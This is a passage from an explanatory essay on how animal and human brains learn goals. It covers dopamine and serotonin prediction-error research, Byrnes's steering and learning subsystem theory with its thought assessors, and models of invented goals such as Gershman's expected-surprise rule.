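On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, and the value of the wait rises from 0 to 5. On the second, the monkey gets an error of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 as soon as the wait begins, which raises the value of the light to 2.25. On the third, the light produces an error of about 2. Eventually the light is worth 9 and the wait 10, so the juice causes no error. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 10 = −10.

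In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in macaques behave much like a prediction error signal. Typically, the neurons fired faster for unexpected juice or for a cue that predicted juice, did not respond to fully expected juice, and slowed down when expected juice did not come. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons in those experiments fitted this pattern.

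Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning. A rat that already knows that a tone predicts food learns little about a light added to the tone, because the food no longer produces an error. Psychologists call this blocking. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived, and the rats learned about the added cue.

However, such stimulation may teach rats what follows a cue rather than how much the cue is worth. In three experiments in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned that one event followed another. The rats associated the earlier cue with whatever came next, whether that was a reward or another worthless cue, but the cue did not become valuable in itself.

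### Differences among dopamine neurons

Dudhabhate and Costa's review describes much more variety among dopamine neurons than the simplest version of the theory, in which they all broadcast the same δ. Dopamine neurons that send fibres to different regions differ in their activity and in the genes they express, and many do not signal reward errors. Reward-error signals are clearest in neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens. Other neurons track movement or the history of recent rewards, and some respond when one reward unexpectedly replaces another of similar size.

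Defenders of the reward-error account can keep it by proposing that the brain computes several values and several errors. In a model by Beren Millidge and colleagues, different dopamine neurons update the values of different types of reward. Suppose a cue predicts 4 units of food and 1 of water. A hungry mouse that weights food at 2 and water at 0.5 values the cue at 8.5. Once the mouse has eaten and become thirsty, the weights might be 0 and 2, so it values the cue at 2 without having to learn anything new. This fits evidence that dopamine responses to a particular food shrink as soon as the animal stops valuing that food. But the dopamine signals then no longer measure all rewards on a single scale, so the brain has to combine the values somewhere else.

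The theory also had to explain why dopamine in the accumbens sometimes climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. If the values of successive steps are 8.1, 9 and 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, each prediction error is zero, since 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 and 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. Samuel Gershman pointed out in 2014 that the errors grow if value rises more steeply near the goal. With values of 4, 6 and 10, they are 1.4 and then 3. However, *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that the climb depends on the time between trials, which Gershman's version does not obviously predict.

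### An error about actions

Dopamine in the tail (the rear end) of the striatum hardly responds to reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to poke a central port and listen to a burst of tones. Mostly low tones meant water at one side port, and mostly high tones meant water at the other. In the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, dopamine rose when the mouse got water and dipped when it didn't. In the tail, dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain.

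Greenstreet and colleagues argue that this dopamine signals an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly its past behaviour predicted that action. The error does not depend on how much water the mouse receives. If a mouse turns left after low tones half the time, turning left gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it turns left 90 per cent of the time, the error is only 0.1.

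The recordings fitted this well. The signal shrank as the mice learned, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning angle. It was smaller when a mouse repeated the turn it had last made for the same sound, and larger when white noise replaced a familiar sound. Giving more or less water than the mouse expected had no significant effect.

Next, the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice increasingly favoured the turn that the stimulation had accompanied. The stimulation didn't make them more likely to turn that way on the same trial, so the dopamine reinforced the turn without triggering it. The mice also didn't prefer places where they received the stimulation, so they apparently didn't find it rewarding.

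A learner with only this error could never master the task, because it would start by turning left and right equally often and keep doing so. In simulations, a second learner used reward errors to find the right turns, and the action errors then strengthened those turns through repetition. Together they learned faster than the reward learner alone, and control gradually passed to the habit. Real mice showed a similar change. Silencing cells in the tail had no significant effect early in training, but the effect grew steadily once mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time.

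Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats such as loud sounds and puffs of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in their mice too. Separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals. The turning experiments are still good evidence for a policy that does not depend on the current value of the options, as Hayden and Niv proposed, although these mice needed reward to learn it.

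### Errors about neutral cues

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) played rats two pairs of sounds, A followed by B and C followed by D, without any reward. At first, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum rose at every sound. The response faded with repetition, but faster for B and D, which the rats could predict from the preceding sound.

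The rats heard all four sounds equally often, so novelty alone does not explain the difference. In five other rats, the researchers reversed the order of each pair, and the response to B and D returned as soon as these sounds came first. In a third group of six, they swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. Dopamine rose again for the second sound, though the rise took a few seconds to develop.

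The researchers then paired B with food pellets, and dopamine at the same recording sites behaved like an ordinary reward error. Finally, they played A and C without food. Rats checked the food port more during A, although food had never followed it, so they must have connected A to B and B to food. Oddly, dopamine rose about as much for C as for A. When the researchers silenced the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex in a separate group of rats, the dopamine response to A was smaller and the rats did not favour A over C.

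A defender of the reward-error account could say that new sounds are mildly rewarding because they may be informative. Costa and colleagues reply that the response to A and C should then have grown with training, as the response to B did once food followed it, but it shrank. That reply is weak if the reward of novelty wears off. A rat that found new sounds slightly rewarding would learn that A predicts B, so B would surprise it less, as the recordings showed. The swap is harder to explain if dopamine tracks only reward. D was about as familiar as B, so a rat that tracked only value should have noticed no difference when D replaced B. The swap result comes from only six rats, but it is the study's best evidence that dopamine can signal an error about which event occurred.

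An error of this kind could teach a rat that a lever predicts salt long before the rat needs any, as Robinson and Berridge's rats must have learned.

### Learning more from rarer rewards

Reinforcement learning models usually treat the learning rate, the fraction of each error that the animal corrects, as a number the modeller chooses. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that it depends on the time between rewards. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and then got a drop of sugar water. The groups differed only in how long they waited between trials, and the researchers counted how many trials passed before the mice started licking in response to the tone.

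| Wait between trials | Trials needed to learn |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 1 minute | 94 |
| 5 minutes | 17 |
| 10 minutes | 9 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 |

With waits of up to ten minutes, mice that waited ten times as long needed about a tenth as many trials to learn, so these groups all took about the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials with one-minute waits and after 3.6 with ten-minute waits. The rule failed for one-hour waits, for which it predicted 1.3 trials.

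Mice with longer waits also had fewer trials a day, but this did not explain their faster learning. Mice that had six trials a day at one-minute intervals learned no faster per trial than mice that had fifty, even when they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. For mice that waited ten minutes between trials, extra tones during the wait had no clear effect, and extra chocolate milk slowed learning only slightly. When the sugar water followed only half the tones, mice learned after about 45 rewards, close to half the usual number. The time between rewards of the same kind therefore seems to matter more than the time between tones.

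Burke and colleagues explain the rule with a retrospective model called ANCCR. Each time a reward arrives, the animal updates its estimate of how often the tone comes before a reward, and then uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a prediction:

P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

If the tone comes before 90 per cent of rewards, but tones are three times as common as rewards, the chance that a tone brings a reward is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. The animal should estimate both the 0.9 and the 1/3 over the same stretch of the past. The rates of tones and rewards change continuously, but the animal can update the 0.9 only when a reward arrives, so each reward has to change the estimate more when rewards are rarer. For example, an animal that gets a reward every minute and corrects its estimate by 1 per cent each time keeps about 37 per cent of its old estimate after 100 minutes. If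 rewards come every ten minutes, correcting by 10 per cent each time leaves about 35 per cent. In this model, dopamine controls whether the animal learns about what came before an event, and so helps to set the learning rate.

Burke and colleagues drew a second argument against the standard model from the same mice. In the juice example, missing juice on the third trial would produce an error of −7.5, while the light produces an error of only 2. The model therefore predicts that dopamine should start to dip for missing rewards no later than it starts to respond to the cue. In mice that got sugar water after half the tones, dopamine began responding to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip appeared only after about 107. A version of the theory in which animals learn the timing of rewards later might still fit these results.

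Defenders of temporal-difference learning have evidence against ANCCR too. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that water followed an odour, A, three times in four. One group then also got water at other times without warning. These mice licked less at odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell. A second group got the same extra water, but always after another odour, C. They licked for A as much as before, and their dopamine response to it fell much less. Odour A came before half of all rewards in both groups, so looking back from each reward would not distinguish the groups.

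Temporal-difference learning can explain the fall if the wait between trials has a value. If odour A is worth 7 and the wait 1, the odour produces an error of 0.9 × 7 − 1 = 5.3. If unannounced water raises the value of the wait to 4, the error is only 2.3. But this explanation depends on which moments of the wait the mice can tell apart. If they timed the wait perfectly, the fall should have appeared in both groups. Qian and colleagues found that neural networks trained on temporal-difference errors developed suitable states by themselves, which makes the assumption about what mice can tell apart less arbitrary.

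*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends ANCCR by proposing that mice may treat odours A and C as alike because both lead to water. On this account, as long as some odour comes before every reward, the general link between odours and water survives and protects the link with A. ANCCR therefore needs an extra assumption to explain the odour results. Temporal-difference learning has no principled explanation for the spacing rule. Burke and colleagues fitted the behaviour roughly by making the temporal-difference learning rate proportional to the wait, but nothing in the theory required that change.

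### Wanting and liking

Most of these models give an outcome a single value, but Kent Berridge's work suggests that it has at least two. He distinguishes "liking" from "wanting" based on experiments that measured each separately. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can judge "liking" from a rat's face and "wanting" from how hard it works for the food.

In 1998 Berridge and Terry Robinson described rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the striatum. The rats made no attempt to eat and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips at sugar as much as healthy rats did. Too much dopamine increases "wanting". In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues studied mutant mice that clear dopamine slowly from the space between neurons. These mice ran more directly to a sweet food than normal mice, but showed no more pleasure at the taste.

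In a third experiment, in 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into rats' nucleus accumbens. A cue for sugar then made the rats press a lever far more than usual, even though no sugar came and they didn't like sugar any better. The extra pressing came mainly while the cue was present, which is hard to explain if dopamine only changes what animals learn. *Putting desire on a budget* describes the disagreement as being about whether dopamine helps animals learn what is valuable or express values they have already learned.

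Not all the evidence favours Berridge. *Compromised NMDA/Glutamate Receptor Expression in Dopaminergic Neurons Impairs Instrumental Learning* describes mice whose dopamine neurons lacked a receptor that helps them fire in bursts. These mice had trouble learning which actions earned a reward, but approached cues for reward normally. If bursts of dopamine made cues attractive, these mice should have approached them less. However, steady dopamine release may have been enough to make the cues attractive, and the researchers acknowledge limits to what the experiment can show.

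An economist who inferred a dopamine-depleted rat's utilities from its choices would conclude that sugar was worth nothing to it, but the rat's facial expressions would suggest that it liked sugar as much as ever. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called utility inferred from choices decision utility, and utility measured as pleasure experienced utility. The difference between them doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which concerns only preferences between gambles. But it means that sugar has no single utility, and that a number inferred from choices can't be trusted to measure pleasure. If a goal is whatever an animal's behaviour is organised towards, "wanting" sets the goal, though "liking" can still shape it through learning, as in Dayan's model.

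### Doya's proposal for the other neuromodulators

In *Metalearning and neuromodulation* (2002), the neuroscientist Kenji Doya assigned each of four neuromodulators a role in reinforcement learning. Dopamine carries the temporal-difference error, and the other three control the learner's settings.

Serotonin sets the discount factor *γ*. Suppose an animal can have 2 units of food after one step or 5 after twelve. When *γ* is 0.9, the two rewards are worth 1.8 and 1.4, so the animal takes the smaller one. When *γ* is 0.98, they are worth about 2 and 3.9, so it waits for the larger one.

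Noradrenaline sets how random choices are. With a setting *β* added, the usual formula for noisy choice gives the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(value of A − value of B)))

where a higher *β* makes choices less random. If A is worth 1 more than B, the animal chooses A 73 per cent of the time when *β* is 1 and 98 per cent when *β* is 4.

Acetylcholine sets the learning rate.

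Experiments on patience partly support the idea that serotonin sets the discount factor. Miyazaki, Doya and colleagues reported in 2014 that stimulating serotonin neurons made mice wait longer for food. In 2018 they found that this happened when the chance of food was 75 per cent but not when it was 50 or 25 per cent. A higher discount factor should make any delayed reward more worth waiting for, so they proposed instead that serotonin makes mice more confident that food is coming.

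Recordings suggest that serotonin neurons carry a signal closer to value itself. *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales* reports that 23 neurons fired most for cues that predicted reward, less for neutral cues and least for cues that predicted punishment. If the neurons had been signalling importance, they should have fired more for punishment cues than for neutral ones. *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value* reports that serotonin release in the striatum also rises with the value of a reward.

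In *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system*, Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2025) propose that serotonin neurons signal the total future reward an animal expects, with extra firing when that expectation rises. This would explain the long-standing puzzle of why both rewards and punishments can excite them. If a mouse is expecting a shock worth −5, its expected future reward rises by 5 once the shock is over. In *Serotonin Signals the Brain's Best Guess About Future Rewards*, Richard Naud, one of the researchers, describes serotonin as encoding the expected value of an environment or a course of action.

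A follow-up analysis shows that such a signal is hard to distinguish from need. According to the peer reviews of *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, activity between trials reflected rewards over roughly the last 100 trials on average, ranging from 30 to 300 across neurons. Over that many trials, a mouse also becomes less thirsty as it drinks. Thirst explained the slow changes in the mice's licking better than value did, and few neurons clearly encoded value. So Doya may have been right that serotonin affects patience, but was probably wrong that it does so simply by setting *γ*.

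The evidence on noradrenaline is similarly mixed. In 2014 Gowan Tervo and colleagues increased the noradrenaline signal to part of the frontal cortex in rats playing against a computer that tried to predict their choices, and the rats chose more randomly. Noradrenaline can therefore change how randomly rats choose, but if it simply raised *β*, the rats would have chosen less randomly.

John Reynolds and colleagues reported in 2022 that synapses in the striatum strengthen when a pause in acetylcholine coincides with a burst of dopamine. Acetylcholine therefore helps to control learning, but not alone. If Burke and colleagues are right, dopamine also sets the learning rate, which Doya had assigned to acetylcholine. Doya was probably right that neuromodulators control settings such as the learning rate, but the evidence is against each one controlling only a single setting.

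### Which signals specify goals

A signal can change what an animal does without giving it a goal. A higher discount factor *γ* can make an animal wait for 5 units of food instead of taking 2 immediately, but food was already a reward before *γ* changed. A signal specifies a goal only if it helps determine which outcomes the animal seeks at all.

By this test, the signals for hunger and thirst specify goals. When Richman and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons in mice, the mice started choosing water even though they didn't need it. Noradrenaline and acetylcholine, as Doya describes them, only tune learning and choice. The action errors in the tail of the striatum also only tune learning and choice, because they strengthen whatever the mouse already does. Errors about neutral sounds teach a rat what to expect without making any of it valuable to the rat.

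Serotonin is harder to classify. In mammals it mostly seems to adjust behaviour rather than set goals, even if its neurons do encode value. In 2015 Madalena Fonseca and colleagues found that stimulating serotonin neurons made mice wait longer, but the mice did not seek out the stimulation. A signal can therefore track how good an animal's prospects are without making anything more attractive. In the worm, serotonin keeps the animal on a patch of food, which is closer to setting a goal.

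Dopamine can both create new goals and influence which goal an animal pursues at a given moment. When it carries reward prediction errors, it passes the value of juice back to the light that predicts it. Animals will work for such cues even for their own sake, so the cues become new goals. Dopamine can also favor one pursuit over others by increasing "wanting". But reward prediction errors can spread value only from something that is already rewarding.

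## How inborn signals come to steer learned and abstract goals

People work for many things that no sensor in the body detects, such as the respect of their colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, called this a mystery in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The appeal of a good smell is easy to explain, because genes can specify a connection from smell receptors to dopamine neurons. But to notice that they have lost others' respect, people have to combine facial expressions, tones of voice and memories of who matters, which takes a large part of the brain. Sutskever still thinks the wish for good social standing is inborn, because nearly everyone has it, including people with serious mental and emotional problems.

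Sutskever had one guess about how genes might do this, though he thinks it is probably wrong. Neurons in the cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, so the cortex forms regions, and these lie in much the same place from person to person. Genes could therefore attach a reward to a location, so that activity there feels good. But some children have half of their brain surgically removed, and all the usual regions end up in the remaining half. A reward tied to a fixed location would then be attached to the wrong thing or to nothing.

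Ordinary learning must explain part of the wish for approval. A baby gets food and warmth from people who smile at it, so smiles could become valuable just as a light that predicts juice does. But company also seems to be a need in its own right. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and drive an isolated mouse to seek company. Wanting respect requires much more than this drive, because a person must also be able to tell what other people think of them.

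### Two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2026) that the brain has two parts. The learning subsystem, more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its connections start out more or less random, so it produces nothing useful at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It carries out instructions encoded in the genes, such as getting goosebumps in the cold, and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

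Byrnes argues that genes can't connect an inborn reaction directly to a learned idea. For example, mice run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which often means a bird of prey, without having to learn to. The visual cortex may also come to represent such shapes after birth, but which neurons respond to them depends on the mouse's experience, so genes can't specify a connection from those neurons to the circuit that triggers running.

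The steering subsystem therefore needs sensory circuits of its own. For vision it has the superior colliculus in the midbrain, which detects motion, faces and threats without learning what they look like. Taste also has an inborn route through the brainstem. On Byrnes's account, an animal needs both these inborn circuits, which detect a few fixed cues, and separate circuits that learn patterns evolution could not have anticipated, such as the smell of a particular tree. Some biologists see the two sets as clumsy duplication.

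The division looks a little like the discredited "triune brain" theory of the 1960s, which held that a mammalian brain grew on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes agrees that the theory was wrong, because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all its layers. He thinks both of his subsystems are at least half a billion years old, and that fruit flies have a version of each.

### From a flinch to the word "spider"

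The harder part is explaining how the brain gets from a few crude sensors to an idea. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher who runs Convergent Research, used the example of a spider to explain Byrnes's answer in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*.

A small, dark, high-contrast thing scuttles towards a child. Her superior colliculus detects it, and her steering subsystem makes her flinch and sends out a negative reward. None of this requires her to know what a spider is. Meanwhile, a group of neurons in her learning subsystem receives signals from much of the cortex, including whatever ideas are active. A moment later, it also receives a signal indicating whether she flinched. Its connections change until it can use the cortical signals to predict the flinch signal. Byrnes calls such a group a thought assessor.

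Suppose the forecast is the sum of the weights of the active ideas, and every weight starts at zero. The child is in the kitchen when the first spider appears, so the ideas "spider" and "kitchen" are both active. She flinches, which counts as 1, but the forecast was 0, so the error is 1. If the weight of each active idea changes by half the error, both weights rise to 0.5. She then spends three mornings in the kitchen without a spider. Each time the forecast is too high, so the weight for "kitchen" falls to 0.25, then 0.13, then 0.06, while the weight for "spider" stays at 0.5. A second spider in the kitchen raises the weight for "spider" to about 0.72.

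Now her brother says there is a spider on her back. Nothing is moving towards her, so her inborn sensors detect nothing. But her cortex has learned what the word means, so hearing it activates the same idea, and the forecast rises to 0.72. If that is enough to trigger a flinch, she flinches at the word, although the reaction was never trained on words. The steering subsystem contributed only a reaction to a certain kind of movement, and the cortex's own learning extended that reaction to the word.

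The forecasts also go back to the steering subsystem, which can use them to judge plans. In Byrnes's model, a thought it judges bad tends to fade and another replaces it, while a thought it judges good persists and starts to control behaviour. Suppose the child thinks of fetching her ball from the shed, which makes her think of spiders. The forecast rises even though she hasn't seen anything move in the shed. The plan fades, and she thinks of asking her brother to go.

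If the child flinches at the word and this is treated as a correct forecast in the assessor's training, the error is 1 − 0.72 = +0.28, and every false alarm strengthens the fear. Byrnes avoids this with a steering subsystem that can override a forecast using information from its own sensors. If the sensors detect no spider and the subsystem outputs 0, the error is −0.72 and the weight falls to 0.36.

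A learner with a single value for each idea could also come to dislike the word "spider". Unlike a single value, separate forecasts can produce the right reaction, such as a flinch instead of tears. They also allow a forecast of salt to become attractive as soon as the body runs short of sodium, as the lever did for Robinson and Berridge's rats.

### From tickling to embarrassment

Marblestone's interview with Patel also includes an example closer to Sutskever's question. Marblestone imagines that Yann LeCun, a well-known AI researcher, is listening and thinks he has described LeCun's work badly. The thought embarrasses him, although no gene refers to LeCun or to podcasts. On Byrnes's theory, the steering subsystem responds to some crude cues for friendliness and status, and assessors learn to predict those responses. Neurons that represent an important person's annoyance help with that prediction,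 so they become linked to shame.

This also accounts for the children who lost half their brains. An assessor finds the relevant neurons by how well they predict a reaction, so the neurons can be anywhere as long as their signals can reach the assessor.

But the theory is much vaguer about shame than about flinching at spiders. Marblestone can describe the sight that triggers the flinch, but for shame he says only that there are inborn rules of thumb about status. The theory therefore only partly solves Sutskever's puzzle. Someone still has to identify what those rules respond to and show that they are simple enough for genes to specify.

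Laughter is an example that has been worked out in more detail. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone describes Byrnes's idea that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe. Tickling and peekaboo have this effect on babies, and researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. As a child grows, a laughter assessor could learn to respond to milder and more abstract threats, including social ones, until a joke about an awkward dinner produces the same reaction as tickling.

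A computer model supports the idea that a learner can use crude cues to learn a more abstract one. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman proposed that infants start with a detector for one object making another move. The object causing the movement is usually a hand, so infants can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so an infant who can find hands and faces can then learn which way someone is looking. The model shows that this sequence could work, but not that infants' brains use it.

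### Why evolution might supply many training signals

Marblestone has argued since 2016 that brains may learn efficiently because of what evolution trains them to do. In machine learning, a loss function measures the error that training is meant to reduce. Engineers tend to choose simple ones, such as how badly a program predicts the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution produced many specific loss functions for different parts of the brain, some of which start only at a certain stage of development. This would explain how similar learning machinery leads a squirrel to bury nuts and a person to learn a language.

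Songbirds show that a brain can calculate a reward from something it has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a potential mate. Marblestone treats the comparison with the memorised song as something like a thought assessor. But in Byrnes's account an assessor learns by predicting an inborn reaction, and it isn't obvious which reaction the young bird would predict. Songbirds are therefore good evidence for learned rewards in general, but weaker evidence for Byrnes's account of how the brain produces them.

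Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the brain region where they learn associations. This arrangement would suit an animal that trains many assessors separately. The threat signals in the tail of the striatum suggest that mammals may have a similar arrangement.

### What the anatomy supports

The theory predicts that the steering subsystem should contain many specialised circuits, while the learning subsystem should repeat a few general ones. Recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they use, show roughly this pattern. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports that neuron types are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum have far more neurons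 but mostly repeat the same types. Many researchers had expected the opposite, and one had estimated that the cortex alone might contain 1,000 types.

Chen and Macosko, who helped to produce one of these atlases, adopt Byrnes's two subsystems to explain the difference. They compare how fast the number of types rises with the number of neurons:

number of types ∝ (number of neurons)ᵏ

A region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types if *k* were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if *k* were 1.2. These exponents are invented, but Chen and Macosko put the learning subsystem's exponent below 1 and the steering subsystem's above 1. They suggest that a larger cortex is like an artificial network with more adjustable weights, while a larger steering subsystem has more instructions.

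The variety of cells does not show what the instructions are for. Chen and Macosko's own example is swallowing, in which the brainstem has to time dozens of muscles and coordinate them with breathing. A brainstem full of such reflexes would need many types of neuron even if none of its signals trained the cortex.

Stimulation experiments offer more direct evidence that these regions supply motives. In rodents, activating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itch, nausea or the effects of social isolation. Chen and Macosko also cite case studies of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. Marblestone's example depends on shame. However, the stimulation may have reached fibres that serve other regions, and a few case studies can't show how a thought would normally trigger the feeling.

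"Hardwired" is also too strong a word for the steering subsystem. Puberty, body fat and an animal's rank all change the strength of its drives. Chen and Macosko compare this to updating a variable in a program, rather than gradually adjusting connections as the cortex does when it learns. If that is right, the division into two subsystems still holds, but it would seem less useful if the hypothalamus turned out to learn complicated patterns as the cortex does.

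### Results that would count against the theory

The thought assessors are the conjectural part, since no experiment has shown that they work as Byrnes describes. He thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them, mainly in the striatum and related areas. Marblestone told Patel that the theory was "very speculative", and in Asterisk he calls it "far from validated in its details".

An experiment could test the training step. Experimenters would play a tone to a mouse before a dark shape expands above it. They would let the mouse see the shape but silence the signal that the relevant assessor normally receives when the mouse's inborn escape reaction begins. If Byrnes is right, the tone should not come to trigger an escape. If it did so as quickly as in other mice, the assessor could not have learned from that signal, which would be strong evidence against his account. The treated mice would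 also have to learn normally that a second tone predicts water, to show that the treatment had not just made them bad at learning. The main obstacle is finding the right signal, which Marblestone expects to take large brain-mapping projects.

The theory predicts separate forecasts of salt, flinching and so on. Recordings would also count against it if a thorough search of the striatum and amygdala found only a single forecast of how good or bad things were about to be.

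### Goals as programs

Inborn reactions explain some abstract wishes better than others. Gareth Wild set himself the goal of parking in every space in a supermarket car park. He may have wanted to amuse his friends, but that doesn't explain why he chose this goal over other amusing ones.

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, studied how people come up with such goals. They put people in a virtual child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They discarded unclear or unsuitable entries and translated the remaining 98 games by hand into short computer programs. Each program reads a record of what a player does and returns a score.

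One simple game might be to stand on the rug and throw balls into a bin. Its program would check for a sequence in which the player holds a ball while on the rug, the ball flies through the air, and it comes to rest in the bin. If three of a player's five throws land in the bin, but she made one of those three from the bed, her score is 2. Moving the bin onto the bed or requiring a bounce off the wall makes a new game from mostly the same parts.

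People often reused the same structures in their games. The five most common accounted for almost half of all occurrences, although half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. People also used what they knew about objects. Several threw balls and a few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a program that invents games. It scores each candidate by

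fitness = *θ* · *φ*(game)

where *φ* lists 89 features of the game, such as its length and whether its parts relate to one another, and *θ* gives the weight of each. The program learned the weights by comparing real games with randomly damaged copies of them. It then altered and recombined games, sorted them by type and kept the fittest of each type.

A hundred other people rated a sample of the games without knowing where they came from. When a generated game was of the same type as a real one, people rated the two about equally on every measure, including human-likeness. For types that no participant had invented, the generated games scored about 1.4 points lower than real ones for human-likeness on a five-point scale, and about one point lower for fun. These generated games often combined sensible parts that had little to do with each other.

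The programs describe what would count as success in a game, but not why anyone would want to succeed. The fitness score doesn't supply a motive either, because it measures how closely a game resembles ones people have already made. Davidson and colleagues leave out curiosity and learning progress, which might guide the choice of a goal, and suggest adding them later. They also say it isn't obvious how to write a program for an abstract goal such as doing well in school.

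### Choosing goals by expected surprise

Samuel Gershman has proposed a rule for choosing among goals. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, starts with an agent that can pick any situation *g* as its goal. It gets a reward of 1 when it reaches *g* and 0 everywhere else. Its value for that goal, *V*, is the discounted reward it would really get by pursuing it, and its estimate of this value is *V̂*. The agent picks the goal with the highest expected sum of future prediction errors:

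*U* = expected total of *δ*₀ + *γδ*₁ + *γ*²*δ*₂ + … = *V* − *V̂*

The sum is simple because the estimates in between cancel, much as the drives did in Keramati and Gutkin's model, and only the first is left. (The estimates have to stay fixed, or change slowly, while the agent makes this calculation.)

Imagine a child in a room with a pencil low on the wall, another that she would have to jump for, and a ceiling she can't reach. If each attempt ends when she succeeds, the values are roughly her chances of success:

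| Goal | Real value | Her estimate | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pencil | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| High pencil | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ceiling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She goes for the high pencil. With practice her estimate rises to 0.6, the expected surprise falls to zero, and she looks for something else to do. An agent that maximised *V* would take the low pencil every time and never try anything new.

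Children do something like this. In a 2023 study by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, most four- and five-year-olds who were told to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, but those who were told to play a game to get the pencil preferred one they had to jump for. When stickers lay at the end of a spiral on the floor, children told to fetch them walked straight there, while most of those told to play followed the spiral. Adults also tend to prefer tasks on which they are improving. These results fit Gershman's rule, but they would also fit a rule that favoured any learning progress. The rules differ when someone expects to learn that a task is less rewarding than she thought, because that would be progress but also a negative surprise.

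Gershman also uses the rule to explain why people and animals sometimes avoid information and sometimes seek it. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing, as the rule predicts if they expect bad surprises. Pigeons preferred an option that gave food half the time to one that gave it every time, if coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming. Gershman explains this by supposing that the pigeons underestimated how good the less reliable option was. Nobody measured their estimates separately, and the rule can fit both results if Gershman is free to assume either too much optimism or too much pessimism.

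The rule itself also poses a problem, because the child has to expect to be surprised without knowing by how much. If she knew that her estimate of 0.2 was 0.4 too low, she would correct it to 0.6 and have no surprise left to seek. She might anticipate surprise by learning which kinds of task tend to go better than she expects, such as those slightly harder than the ones she has mastered. Gershman says that whatever chooses the goals must anticipate these errors, but he hasn't yet turned the framework into a practical algorithm.

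### Whether invented goals still need inborn signals

Gershman's rule can make almost anything a goal, so genes don't need to supply a separate reward for parking spaces. But genes would still have to supply the preference for good surprises. Byrnes lists curiosity as a likely inborn drive, and expected prediction error could be one way for a brain to calculate it. The two accounts are compatible on this point, although Gershman doesn't say which part of the brain would apply the rule.

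The rule also can't keep anyone alive without help. Someone who can get a meal whenever she wants, and knows it, has *V* = *V̂*, so eating promises no surprise and she should always prefer a new game. Gershman has a version that gives some weight to value itself:

α*V* + (1 − α)*U*

With α at 0.2, a meal worth 0.9 scores 0.18, while a new game with the same figures as the high pencil scores 0.44. The game scores higher however hungry she is, because every goal has the same reward of 1. To affect her choice, hunger has to act from outside the rule, either by changing the reward for food or by interrupting the game.

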